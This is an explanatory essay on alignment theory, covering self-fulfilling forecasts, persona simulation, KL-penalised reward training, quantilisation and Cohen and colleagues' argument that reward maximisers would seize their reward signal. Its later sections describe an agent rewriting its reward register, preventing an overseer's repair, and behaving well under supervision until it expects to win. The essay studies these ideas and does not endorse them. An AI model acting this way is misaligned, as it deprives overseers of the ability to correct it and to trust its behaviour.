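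This argument is strong as an account of what pretraining selects for, but weaker as a prediction of what the model will do once people read its outputs and act on them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) observes that historical data gives a model no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. The data contains no cases where the model's forecast affected the outcome, so training doesn't settle how the model will handle them. The data does include examples of people reasoning about the effects of forecasts, and the model could learn to do the same.

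Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If it publishes less than 50%, savers stay calm and the bank fails 2% of the time. If it publishes 50% or more, savers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Forecasts of 2% and 99% are therefore both perfectly accurate. Their average log losses are 0.098 and 0.056, so a forecaster that chose the forecast with the lower loss would publish 99% and almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

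Whether training produces such a forecaster depends on where its data comes from and what gets credit:

- Trained only on old records of banks whose savers saw no forecast, it learns to say 2%.
- Trained on outcomes that follow its published forecasts, it moves towards whatever frequency it observes. From 2% it stays at 2%, but from 60% it would move to 99%, since its own forecasts would be causing the failures. It can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast by accident, but the loss treats each outcome as given and never compares the two.
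- Trained by policy gradient, with accuracy as its reward, it gets credit for outcomes that it caused. If it ever tries forecasts above 50%, it can learn to prefer 99%.

In the last case, the system is an ordinary reinforcement learning policy whose actions are forecasts. Language models can already come close to the middle case, because online text written by earlier models enters the training data of later ones.

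Hubinger and colleagues worry that a capable model might look for self-consistent forecasts without being trained to do so. Even a model that optimises only its present forecast would then favour outcomes that are stable and easy to predict, which may not be good for people. They note that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. People might also help make a forecast come true even if they dislike the outcome. For example, if a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each holder does better by selling, and their combined sales cause the fall.

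The paper considers several remedies. One is to promise to ignore the model's output whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the model to predict a world where that happened. The forecast can't affect a world in which nobody reads it. But the model might think it more likely that someone hacked the generator than that the number came up by chance, and other AIs might still act on what they expect the forecast to be. Asking only about the past also removes the forecast's direct influence, although a model can treat its own existence as evidence about how events turned out. The cleanest remedy would be a model that ignores the effects of its predictions, a property Hudson and colleagues call consequence-blindness. Nobody knows how to train for that reliably, and a forecast can have effects through many channels. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users would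 probably need to ask for predictions of worlds without powerful AIs.

### The wrong author

In the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues describe another danger they consider serious, which would exist even if predictions did not influence events. Prompting a model amounts to asking what would follow if the prompt's text existed, and the model has to infer where such a text might have come from. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labelled the document a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model at least claimed to present one. Asking for better work can produce better work, much as asking for a high return produced one.

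The risk is that the most likely author of exceptionally good work may be an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from humans in 1990, but from a machine in 2022. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, before considering quality, that a hidden, hostile AI wrote a given report. Suppose also that humans write an exceptionally good report once in a million attempts and such an AI once in a hundred. If the report is exceptionally good, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 91%. The model would then mostly write what it predicts a hostile AI would write, perhaps a false solution meant to deceive its readers. It could do this without being superhuman or having seen such an AI in its training data, just as a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence would be an untrustworthy adviser.

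The numbers in this calculation are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests two ways to make a human author more likely. Developers could label all training texts with their true dates and sources, then ask for work from a time or place without powerful AIs. They could also avoid requests beyond the model's ability, which make an AI author more likely without improving the output. According to the paper, these methods should work up to about the level of the best humans or groups of humans, and fail somewhere beyond it.

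A third danger, which the paper calls anthropic capture, is more speculative. A model might assign a high probability to its training data having come from a simulation. A future AI that ran many such simulations could then influence the model's predictions by choosing what happens in them. As a safeguard, the paper proposes a model with a fixed, physical conception of its data source, so that it predicts one actual process of collecting text rather than any data stream that looks similar. It is unclear whether developers could establish that a network has this conception.

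Several less serious problems would mainly make the model useless. It might treat a serious prompt as fiction, which Hubinger and colleagues think more detailed evidence in the prompt would fix. It might also continue the prompt instead of answering it, or recognise its own writing and predict itself, in which case almost any output would count as correct. They expect developers to fix both of these problems for commercial reasons.

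### Whether language models behave like simulators

These arguments all depend on the network being a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that wants to predict well, and a deceptive agent that predicts well to gain power. Each could have a low prediction loss, so we can't distinguish them by loss alone.

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic, makes the fullest recent case for the simulator view. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which David, who secretly wants the job that Linda is applying for, gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to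 represent what each character wants and knows. This is good evidence that it models characters, but it doesn't rule out some further goal behind the modelling.

Much of their other evidence comes from models after further training. In one experiment they describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. The description of a character had changed how the model played it, as one would expect of a simulator. In another case, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model supplied "making paperclips", a stock example in discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in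 Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so the model had probably completed a familiar type of character.

Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that the assistant reuses what the model learned about characters in general. Templeton and colleagues found internal patterns that were active on pretraining texts where people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they strengthened these patterns in an assistant, it showed the same traits. It is harder to tell whether anything besides the character has aims. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. In the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims for it. A shoggoth that played the Assistant well would produce much of the same evidence, though the simpler explanation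 is that no such creature exists.

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which summarises this work, expresses confidence that the account captures an important part of how assistants behave. It leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether models will become less like characters as that training gets longer and more intensive.

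## Generative models fine-tuned or filtered for reward

A developer can combine a base model with a grader in two ways. One is to train the model on the grader's scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The other is to leave the model unchanged, sample several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods produce something between a predictor and a reward maximiser. Where it falls depends largely on the strength of the penalty in the first method and the number of samples in the second.

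### The KL penalty and its optimum

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the base model gives to a whole output $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the grader's score. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL term is the average of $\log\,(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the policy's own outputs. If the policy always gives an output that the base model gives 1% of the time, the term is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and a bit is 0.69 nats). The training objective subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for each nat.

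The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve this equation for $r(x)$, which gives $\beta\log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x))+\beta\log Z$, and put the result into $J$. The base model's probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

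The first term is a constant, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

In the ten-step register example, suppose the model picks a plan at the start, the grader scores each plan by its expected return, and the base model rewrites the register 1% of the time. Rewriting scores 9 and working scores 8, so training multiplies the odds of rewriting by $e^{1/\beta}$. For the last column, suppose also that the model idles after rewriting the register.

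| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Chance of rewriting | Average reward | Average tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1% | 8.01 | 7.92 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 8.03 | 7.79 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 8.60 | 3.20 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 9.00 | 0.04 |

A longer run has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. Each extra step adds 0.2 to the gain from rewriting, while the KL divergence of a policy that always rewrites stays at 4.6 nats. When $\beta$ is 1, the chance of rewriting is 60% in a 30-step run and 99.6% in a 55-step run.

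### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several that tie. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Researchers had already seen milder forms of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained on reward became repetitive and less fluent.

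The penalised optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each output, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this reading, the posterior describes what the base model would have written given that the output was good. Training moves the network as close as possible to this posterior, a technique statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of steps.

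Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They say that maximising reward without the KL term ruins the model, whereas some methods that minimise a similar divergence without being reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the term. The recipe's success must therefore come from the KL term.

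That is a good argument for why the text stays fluent, but it doesn't show that the trained model is a predictor in any sense that makes it safer. The equivalence is exact, so both descriptions give a 60% chance of rewriting at $\beta = 0.2$. Strong enough evidence can overwhelm any prior above zero. Hubinger and colleagues describe a strong penalty as a modest update, and a weak one as treating the evidence as close to absolute truth. The Bayesian reading is still useful because it implies that anything the base model would never write keeps a probability of zero, and that outputs with equal reward keep their relative frequencies. Neither holds for an unrestricted maximiser.

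The formula also describes only the end point of training, not how the network computes an answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account leaves some observations unexplained, such as Bai and colleagues' finding that expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. This pattern is partly explained if the base model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The optimum's average reward is then exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ higher than the base model's, so a divergence of 2 nats gives a gain of two standard deviations, and 8 nats gives a gain of four.

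### Keeping the best of several samples

In best-of-$n$ sampling, $n$ is the number of outputs the filter chooses from. If 1% of plans are rewrites, the chance that at least one of 100 is a rewrite is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%, and the filter will pick it. With 10 samples the chance is 10%, and with 1,000 it is nearly 100%. (The filter has to score plans by their expected return. If it ran all 100 and kept the highest actual return, it would almost always keep an honest run that happened to score 10.)

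The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) imply that the filtered output diverges from the base model by at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. For 100 samples, this bound is 3.6 nats. The actual divergence in the register example is 2.3 nats, the same as with a penalty where $\beta$ is about 0.19.

Over longer runs, the two methods behave differently. Best-of-100 uses only the ranking of the plans, so it picks a rewrite 63% of the time whether rewriting brings one extra point or nineteen. With a fixed-$\beta$ penalty, a larger gain makes a rewrite more likely. This difference matters most for plans the base model would hardly ever produce, because best-of-$n$ filtering can make an output at most $n$ times as likely.

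### Over-optimising a proxy

In the register table, average reward rises as the work disappears. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a less extreme version of this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, to stand in for what people really want, and optimised language models against a separate proxy. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same stage, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both.

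Adding a KL penalty let policies reach a higher proxy score for the same divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that an explicit penalty often does little more than stopping training at a chosen divergence. A penalty can limit how far a policy moves, but it can't identify which of the grader's preferences are mistakes.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data behind the proxy. With $M$ human-style comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, performance grows roughly as

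$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the base model stops bringing real improvement. More comparisons raise the ceiling very slowly. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

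### What an open-minded imitator cannot rule out

So far the base model has had a known, small chance of misbehaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that, if the base model is an ideal imitator, training it on careful people who never tamper with anything doesn't make that chance negligible.

Their imitator is Solomonoff's predictor, which weighs all programs by simplicity, after it has seen a history of actions by trusted people. Call it $\xi$, and let $K(\cdot)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Take any utility function $U$ that scores histories of $m$ steps from 0 to 1, and any event $E$ that happens for the first time at time $t$, after a history $h$. Then for any value $v$ below the best expected utility available, there is a policy that achieves more than $v$ and whose KL divergence from $\xi$,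 over all the remaining steps, is less than

$$\frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(h)\bigr)}{\log 2}.$$

The constant $d$ covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. It doesn't depend on the event, the time or the number of steps. The last term is there because the search needs a target $v$ at which to stop, and a slightly lower $v$ can be shorter to write down. If the numerator is $\Delta$ bits, the proof gives a limit of $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, which is tighter than the printed one.

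The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that the imitator uses to predict the trusted people, and add an instruction: once $E$ has happened, search for actions with high utility and take them.
2. The addition costs at most $\Delta$ bits, so the altered program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
3. Until $E$ happens, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weight.
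4. Every program has an altered twin of this kind. When $E$ happens, the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and the imitator gives the utility-maximising behaviour at least that probability.
5. A policy that always behaves this way diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits.

Suppose no worker in the records ever rewrote the register, the event is the job counter first reaching a million, and $\Delta$ is 20 bits. The imitator must then assign a probability of about one in a million to a worker who rewrites the register from that point on. A policy that always does so incurs a one-time KL divergence of 13.9 nats from the imitator. Over the next 100 steps, rewriting brings 19 more reward than working, so with $\beta$ at 1 the optimal policy rewrites the register 99.4% of the time. Before the event, it can imitate the workers exactly, leaving its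 whole KL allowance for afterwards.

A policy can therefore diverge little from the imitator and still diverge greatly from the people. If the people would never rewrite the register and the imitator gives rewriting it a probability of one in a million, a policy that always rewrites it has a divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people. Good training data only ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what the people do.

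More data doesn't remove the problem, because the bound doesn't include the amount of data. It helps only because more simple events have then already happened, so the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of time step $T$ is one such unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after huge amounts of driving.

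### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to see whether anything similar happens in practice. The model played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the base model Mixtral-8x7B. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

The teacher was also Mixtral, with one trainable layer that adjusted its token probabilities. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, because the agent either found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered or never learned anything. The experiment instead used a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole episode, trained by PPO for 6 million steps. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but one of the four was discarded because it had learned much less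 than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty message back, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, and so more reward. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it managed this less consistently.

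GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7%. It also judged the base model more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of comparisons. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total budget left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20. With the same total budget, a longer conversation has a smaller divergence per token, so a low per-token figure is poor evidence that the model still behaves like its base.

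A policy that the base model would follow once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of 10 nats from that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, then, as the theory predicts, the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the training data than from the base model that imitates them.

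They say clearly that the experiment does not confirm the theorem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and both the model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. In the theorem, near-optimal behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. The silent teacher's behaviour was simple for a more ordinary reason, and it was probably optimal only because of how this classifier scored empty text. The experiment does show reinforcement learning accepting a one-time penalty to reach a simple pattern, then exploiting that pattern with little further penalty.

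### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem assumes ideal imitation, and a real network might give the dangerous behaviour a much lower or higher probability than $2^{-\Delta}$. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff's predictor represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should worry us about systems that come closer to it. This is a reasonable warning about the direction of progress, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that probability for any existing model. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the behaviour remains possible.

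The period that the penalty covers makes a large difference. The theorem concerns one budget for a whole lifetime, in which the agent incurs the penalty for switching once and benefits from then on. Developers usually train on separate episodes, and a model that starts each episode afresh incurs the penalty every time. With the one-in-a-million rewrite and $\beta$ at 1, rewriting gains only 1 in a ten-step episode, so the optimal policy still rewrites about three times in a million. The gain offsets the 13.9-nat penalty only in episodes of about 75 steps or more. The result therefore bears more on long-running agents than on models that answer single questions. A tight enough budget can also prevent the switch, but it gives up much of what training on reward could achieve.

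Finally, the theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but the agent still has to find it. A planner with a good model of the world could work out what to do after an event it had never seen. A policy trained by policy gradient has to try the behaviour first, which it can't have done after an event that has never happened. It is more likely to acquire the behaviour from similar events during training. The silent teacher was easier to find because the agent could get part of the reward from a single empty message.

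### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, which gives up some of the imitator's open-mindedness. This policy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the policy asks the demonstrator to act.

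Suppose three plausible models give rewriting the register a probability of 0, 1% and 3%, and otherwise predict work. The imitator never rewrites, works 97% of the time and asks for help the other 3%. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator, and no policy within the limit would do something the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

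In a toy version, the imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It began with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and in 20 runs no client left.

In theory, the sum of the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking is finite, so requests become rare. But with equal prior weights and the settings of the toy example, the guaranteed limit on that sum is about $10^{50}$, so the reassuring figure of 487 comes from the experiment, not the theorem. The guarantees also require that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidates, which is unrealistic for a person. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that some such restriction is necessary. Without one, an agent must either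 keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe, but it can do better if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a learnable class.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues think training several models separately might be a step towards it, but are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The approach also limits what an AI can do. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what a person couldn't. People can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this, and claim only that their method could allow decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

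Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, make an agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long period of high reward, it has much to lose from trying novel schemes, so it avoids them and can defer to a safe mentor.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler way to limit optimisation. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes an agent called a quantiliser. The quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. In the register example, it rewrites the register 10% of the time when $q$ is 10%, and always when $q$ is 1%.

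A quantiliser makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base. A KL limit gives no such protection against very rare actions, because it restricts an average. If the base distribution rewrites the register one time in a million, as in the earlier example, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% diverges from the base by 4.6 nats and rewrites the register at most 0.01% of the time. Best-of-100 has the same 0.01% cap. A policy restricted only by a KL limit of 4.6 nats can rewrite the register 38% of the time.

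Quantilisation therefore seems to protect much better than a KL penalty against the kind of behaviour in Cohen and colleagues' proof, provided that $q$ is not too small. But the bound is useful only if the base distribution, ordinary behaviour, does little hidden harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget to penalise some failures, but should at least remember those they often commit themselves. Taylor also showed that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason to expect this is that an agent that quantilises ten successive decisions at 10% can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions in environments with a finite number of situations, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

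### Whether reasoning models still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the most advanced language models were trained with KL regularisation to a predictive base policy, and repeated this in the published version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025). This was a fair description of the older training method. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI combined a reward model's score with a KL penalty and optimised with PPO (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Newer methods for training reasoning models vary.

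Many of them start from GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard form includes a KL penalty, which usually penalises the model for diverging from what it was before reinforcement learning. *iGRPO* (2026) keeps this penalty. *BFS-PO* (2026) notes that DAPO, a later variant, removes it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) also sets the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0, arguing that the penalty stops a model from exploring new ways of reasoning and can be harmful over long chains of thought.

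The evidence on how the penalty affects training is also mixed. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that it had no noticeable effect on success rates during training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a penalty when reward came only at the end of a task. But that penalty measured divergence from the policy that had just generated the training data, so it stabilised the updates without keeping the model close to a base model. These are research setups and don't establish what the leading developers do in their largest training runs, but they do show that it isn't safe to assume a reasoning model trained in 2026 had a KL penalty.

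Without the penalty, PPO and GRPO still limit the size of each update, but they don't limit how far the policy can move from the base model in total, so the base model matters mainly as a starting point. In the register example, a policy that starts with a 1% chance of rewriting would keep moving towards 100%, whereas with a penalty at $\beta = 1$ it would settle at 2.7%.

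## The argument that a reward maximiser would seize its reward signal

In the scenario so far, nobody protects the register. A real overseer would probably notice a rewrite and undo it, so the case against reward maximisers has to explain why a reward maximiser would tamper with the register at all, and how it would deal with people who object. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne try to explain both in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An older thought experiment about AIXI partly addresses the same questions.

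### The delusion box

According to Dixon-Luinenburg (2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and would then stop doing whatever its users meant the rewards to teach it. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the idea a formal setting. They put a device called the delusion box between an AIXI-like agent and its inputs. With each action, the agent can also send the box a program, which the box applies to every observation before passing it on. They then compared four agents that differ only in what they value:

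- The reinforcement learning agent values reward, which arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent values observations that show its goal achieved, and prefers them soon. It uses the box whenever faking those observations is quicker than achieving the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of its next observation, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict.
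- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. Observations it has written itself tell it nothing about the world outside, so it has no lasting use for the box.

The reinforcement learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists to use it. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not before. For an average of 0.8, that threshold is 83%. The prediction-seeker is not a generative model, since pretraining doesn't reward a model for making its inputs predictable.

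Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that sets its own reward to 0. The original agent, with its box set to 1, gets full reward for as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that values only its own survival. It can also watch for threats, because it falsifies only the reward and still sees everything else. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, by contrast, have to overwrite the observations that would warn them.

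Ring and Orseau argue most of this informally, and they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. The recommendation is weak because an agent that never deceives itself may still have no reason to do work for anyone, and the knowledge-seeker also has to stop the environment from changing its code.

### What the rewards were about

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent already gives the delusion box a high probability. Cohen and colleagues ask how an agent would come to believe that it could seize its reward. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has experienced is then consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

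Past data can't separate these explanations, because the two numbers have always agreed. An experiment can refute the box explanation. If the agent holds a card marked 1 in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, it receives a reward of 1. No similar experiment could refute the camera explanation, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The paper's abstract says that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent".

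Michael Cohen, the lead author, went through the argument's six assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them lead the agent to try the card.

The agent must first form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen accepts the objection that, on narrow tasks, a trained policy can do well without such hypotheses, through habits that reward has strengthened. But he imagines an agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do really well, it has to use the first few attempts to work out what scores points. *General agents need world models* (2025) supports part of this reply. It proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.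 In the proof, however, the agent is told its goals, so the result doesn't show that it would also model the source of its reward.

A harder objection to answer is that many systems receive no reward once people are using them, and so have no signal to seize. Cohen expects such systems to be of limited use in some jobs, because they can't learn what is wanted as they go. His definition of reward also includes any observation the agent treats as evidence about its goal, such as a user saying "perfect, that's great". This extends the argument to systems without a numerical reward, but the argument then depends on whether the system pursues such remarks for their own sake or only learns from them.

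The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward to gain information when the information is worth more. This assumption can fail, since Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way, but he expects it to hold unless developers make a special effort to prevent it. Rational planning doesn't always favour a test, though. If one explanation is a billion times as likely as the other and only five rewards remain, the agent should continue its work without testing. By AIXI's register threshold of $4/(m-1)$, odds of a billion to one would justify a test only in a run of more than four billion steps.

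The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption, that the agent doesn't consider the camera explanation far less plausible from the start. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that evaluates chess games, so the program would never test the theory. But an agent that works with computers and cameras already has to model them in detail, so the camera explanation adds little complexity.

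One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer explanation, in which reward is what the camera sees except when someone signals that it doesn't count. The extra length makes this explanation less plausible. If the two explanations start out equally probable and the exception adds 10 bits, the camera explanation drops to about 0.1% under AIXI's weighting, but a test is still worthwhile by the register threshold in any run longer than about 4,100 steps. Cohen thinks it is worth finding out whether developers could add enough complexity to stop an agent from considering the camera explanation at all. The argument may be vulnerable here, although neural networks may not weight explanations by program length.

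The fourth assumption is that the agent can run a test without losing much. Cohen expects a highly intelligent agent to find such a test in most cases, but agrees that the assumption fails for an agent with a very short horizon, because even a brief experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. He warns that such an agent might still tamper with whatever marks the end of its horizon. If it counts reward only until a clock signals that an hour has passed, developers should ask whether it could break the clock within that hour, even if taking over the world would take it much longer.

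### When an overseer repairs the register

An agent that has ruled out the box explanation will maximise what the camera sees, but other people can still take the card away. Similarly, in the register example, the overseer might repair the register after it has given two steps of false reward, unless the agent spends one extra step preventing the repair.

An agent that always works has an expected return of 16 over 20 steps. If it rewrites the register but doesn't prevent the repair, it gets 0 for the rewrite, 2 before the repair and $0.8 \times 17 = 13.6$ from ordinary work afterwards, for a total of 15.6. If it also prevents the repair, it gets nothing for the first two steps and 18 in total over the rest.

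| Steps ($m$) | Always working | Rewriting only | Rewriting and preventing repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 20 | 16 | 15.6 | 18 |
| 100 | 80 | 79.6 | 98 |

If the agent rewrites its reward signal without preventing the repair, it gets 0.4 less reward than it would by working, however long the run, and it loses more if it rewrites the signal again after each repair. If it also prevents the repair, it gets $m-2$, which exceeds the $0.8m$ from working when there are more than 10 steps. The agent then resists correction because preventing the repair increases its total reward, even though its definition includes nothing about survival or control. In a shorter run, it would work and leave the overseer alone.

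Quicker repairs lower the return from rewriting alone, but an agent that prevents the repair gets $m-2$ whether the overseer would have come after two steps or one. This is why Cohen and colleagues argue that such an agent would come into conflict with people and not just sit idle.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent could win that conflict. The first is that some available course of action would secure the signal and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it. The second is that such an agent would probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. If failure means that the overseer cuts off all further reward, and prevention succeeds with probability $s$, the agent needs $s(m-2) > 0.8m$ over a run of $m$ steps. That requires a success rate above 89% over 20 steps and above 82% over 100. At 80% or less, no run is long enough.

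A maximiser that doubts it would succeed will therefore keep working. Cohen makes a similar point in reply to the suggestion that an agent could set its own reward memory to the maximum, which seems far easier than defeating humanity. He argues that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would have no reason to expect the high reward to last. He concludes that it wouldn't try anything conspicuous until it could also protect the result. If he is right, good behaviour under effective supervision is weak evidence of how the same agent would behave once it expected to win.

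One objection is that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Developers can also limit what an agent can do. Cohen himself proposes sealing an operator in a room with the agent, which could act only by displaying text to that person. Each episode would end before the operator left, and the agent would care only about reward within the episode. It might flatter or manipulate the operator, but it would gain nothing from events outside the room. It could still learn from all previous episodes, because the amount of experience an agent learns from is separate from the period over which it maximises reward. However, people would get only what the operator could understand and remember.

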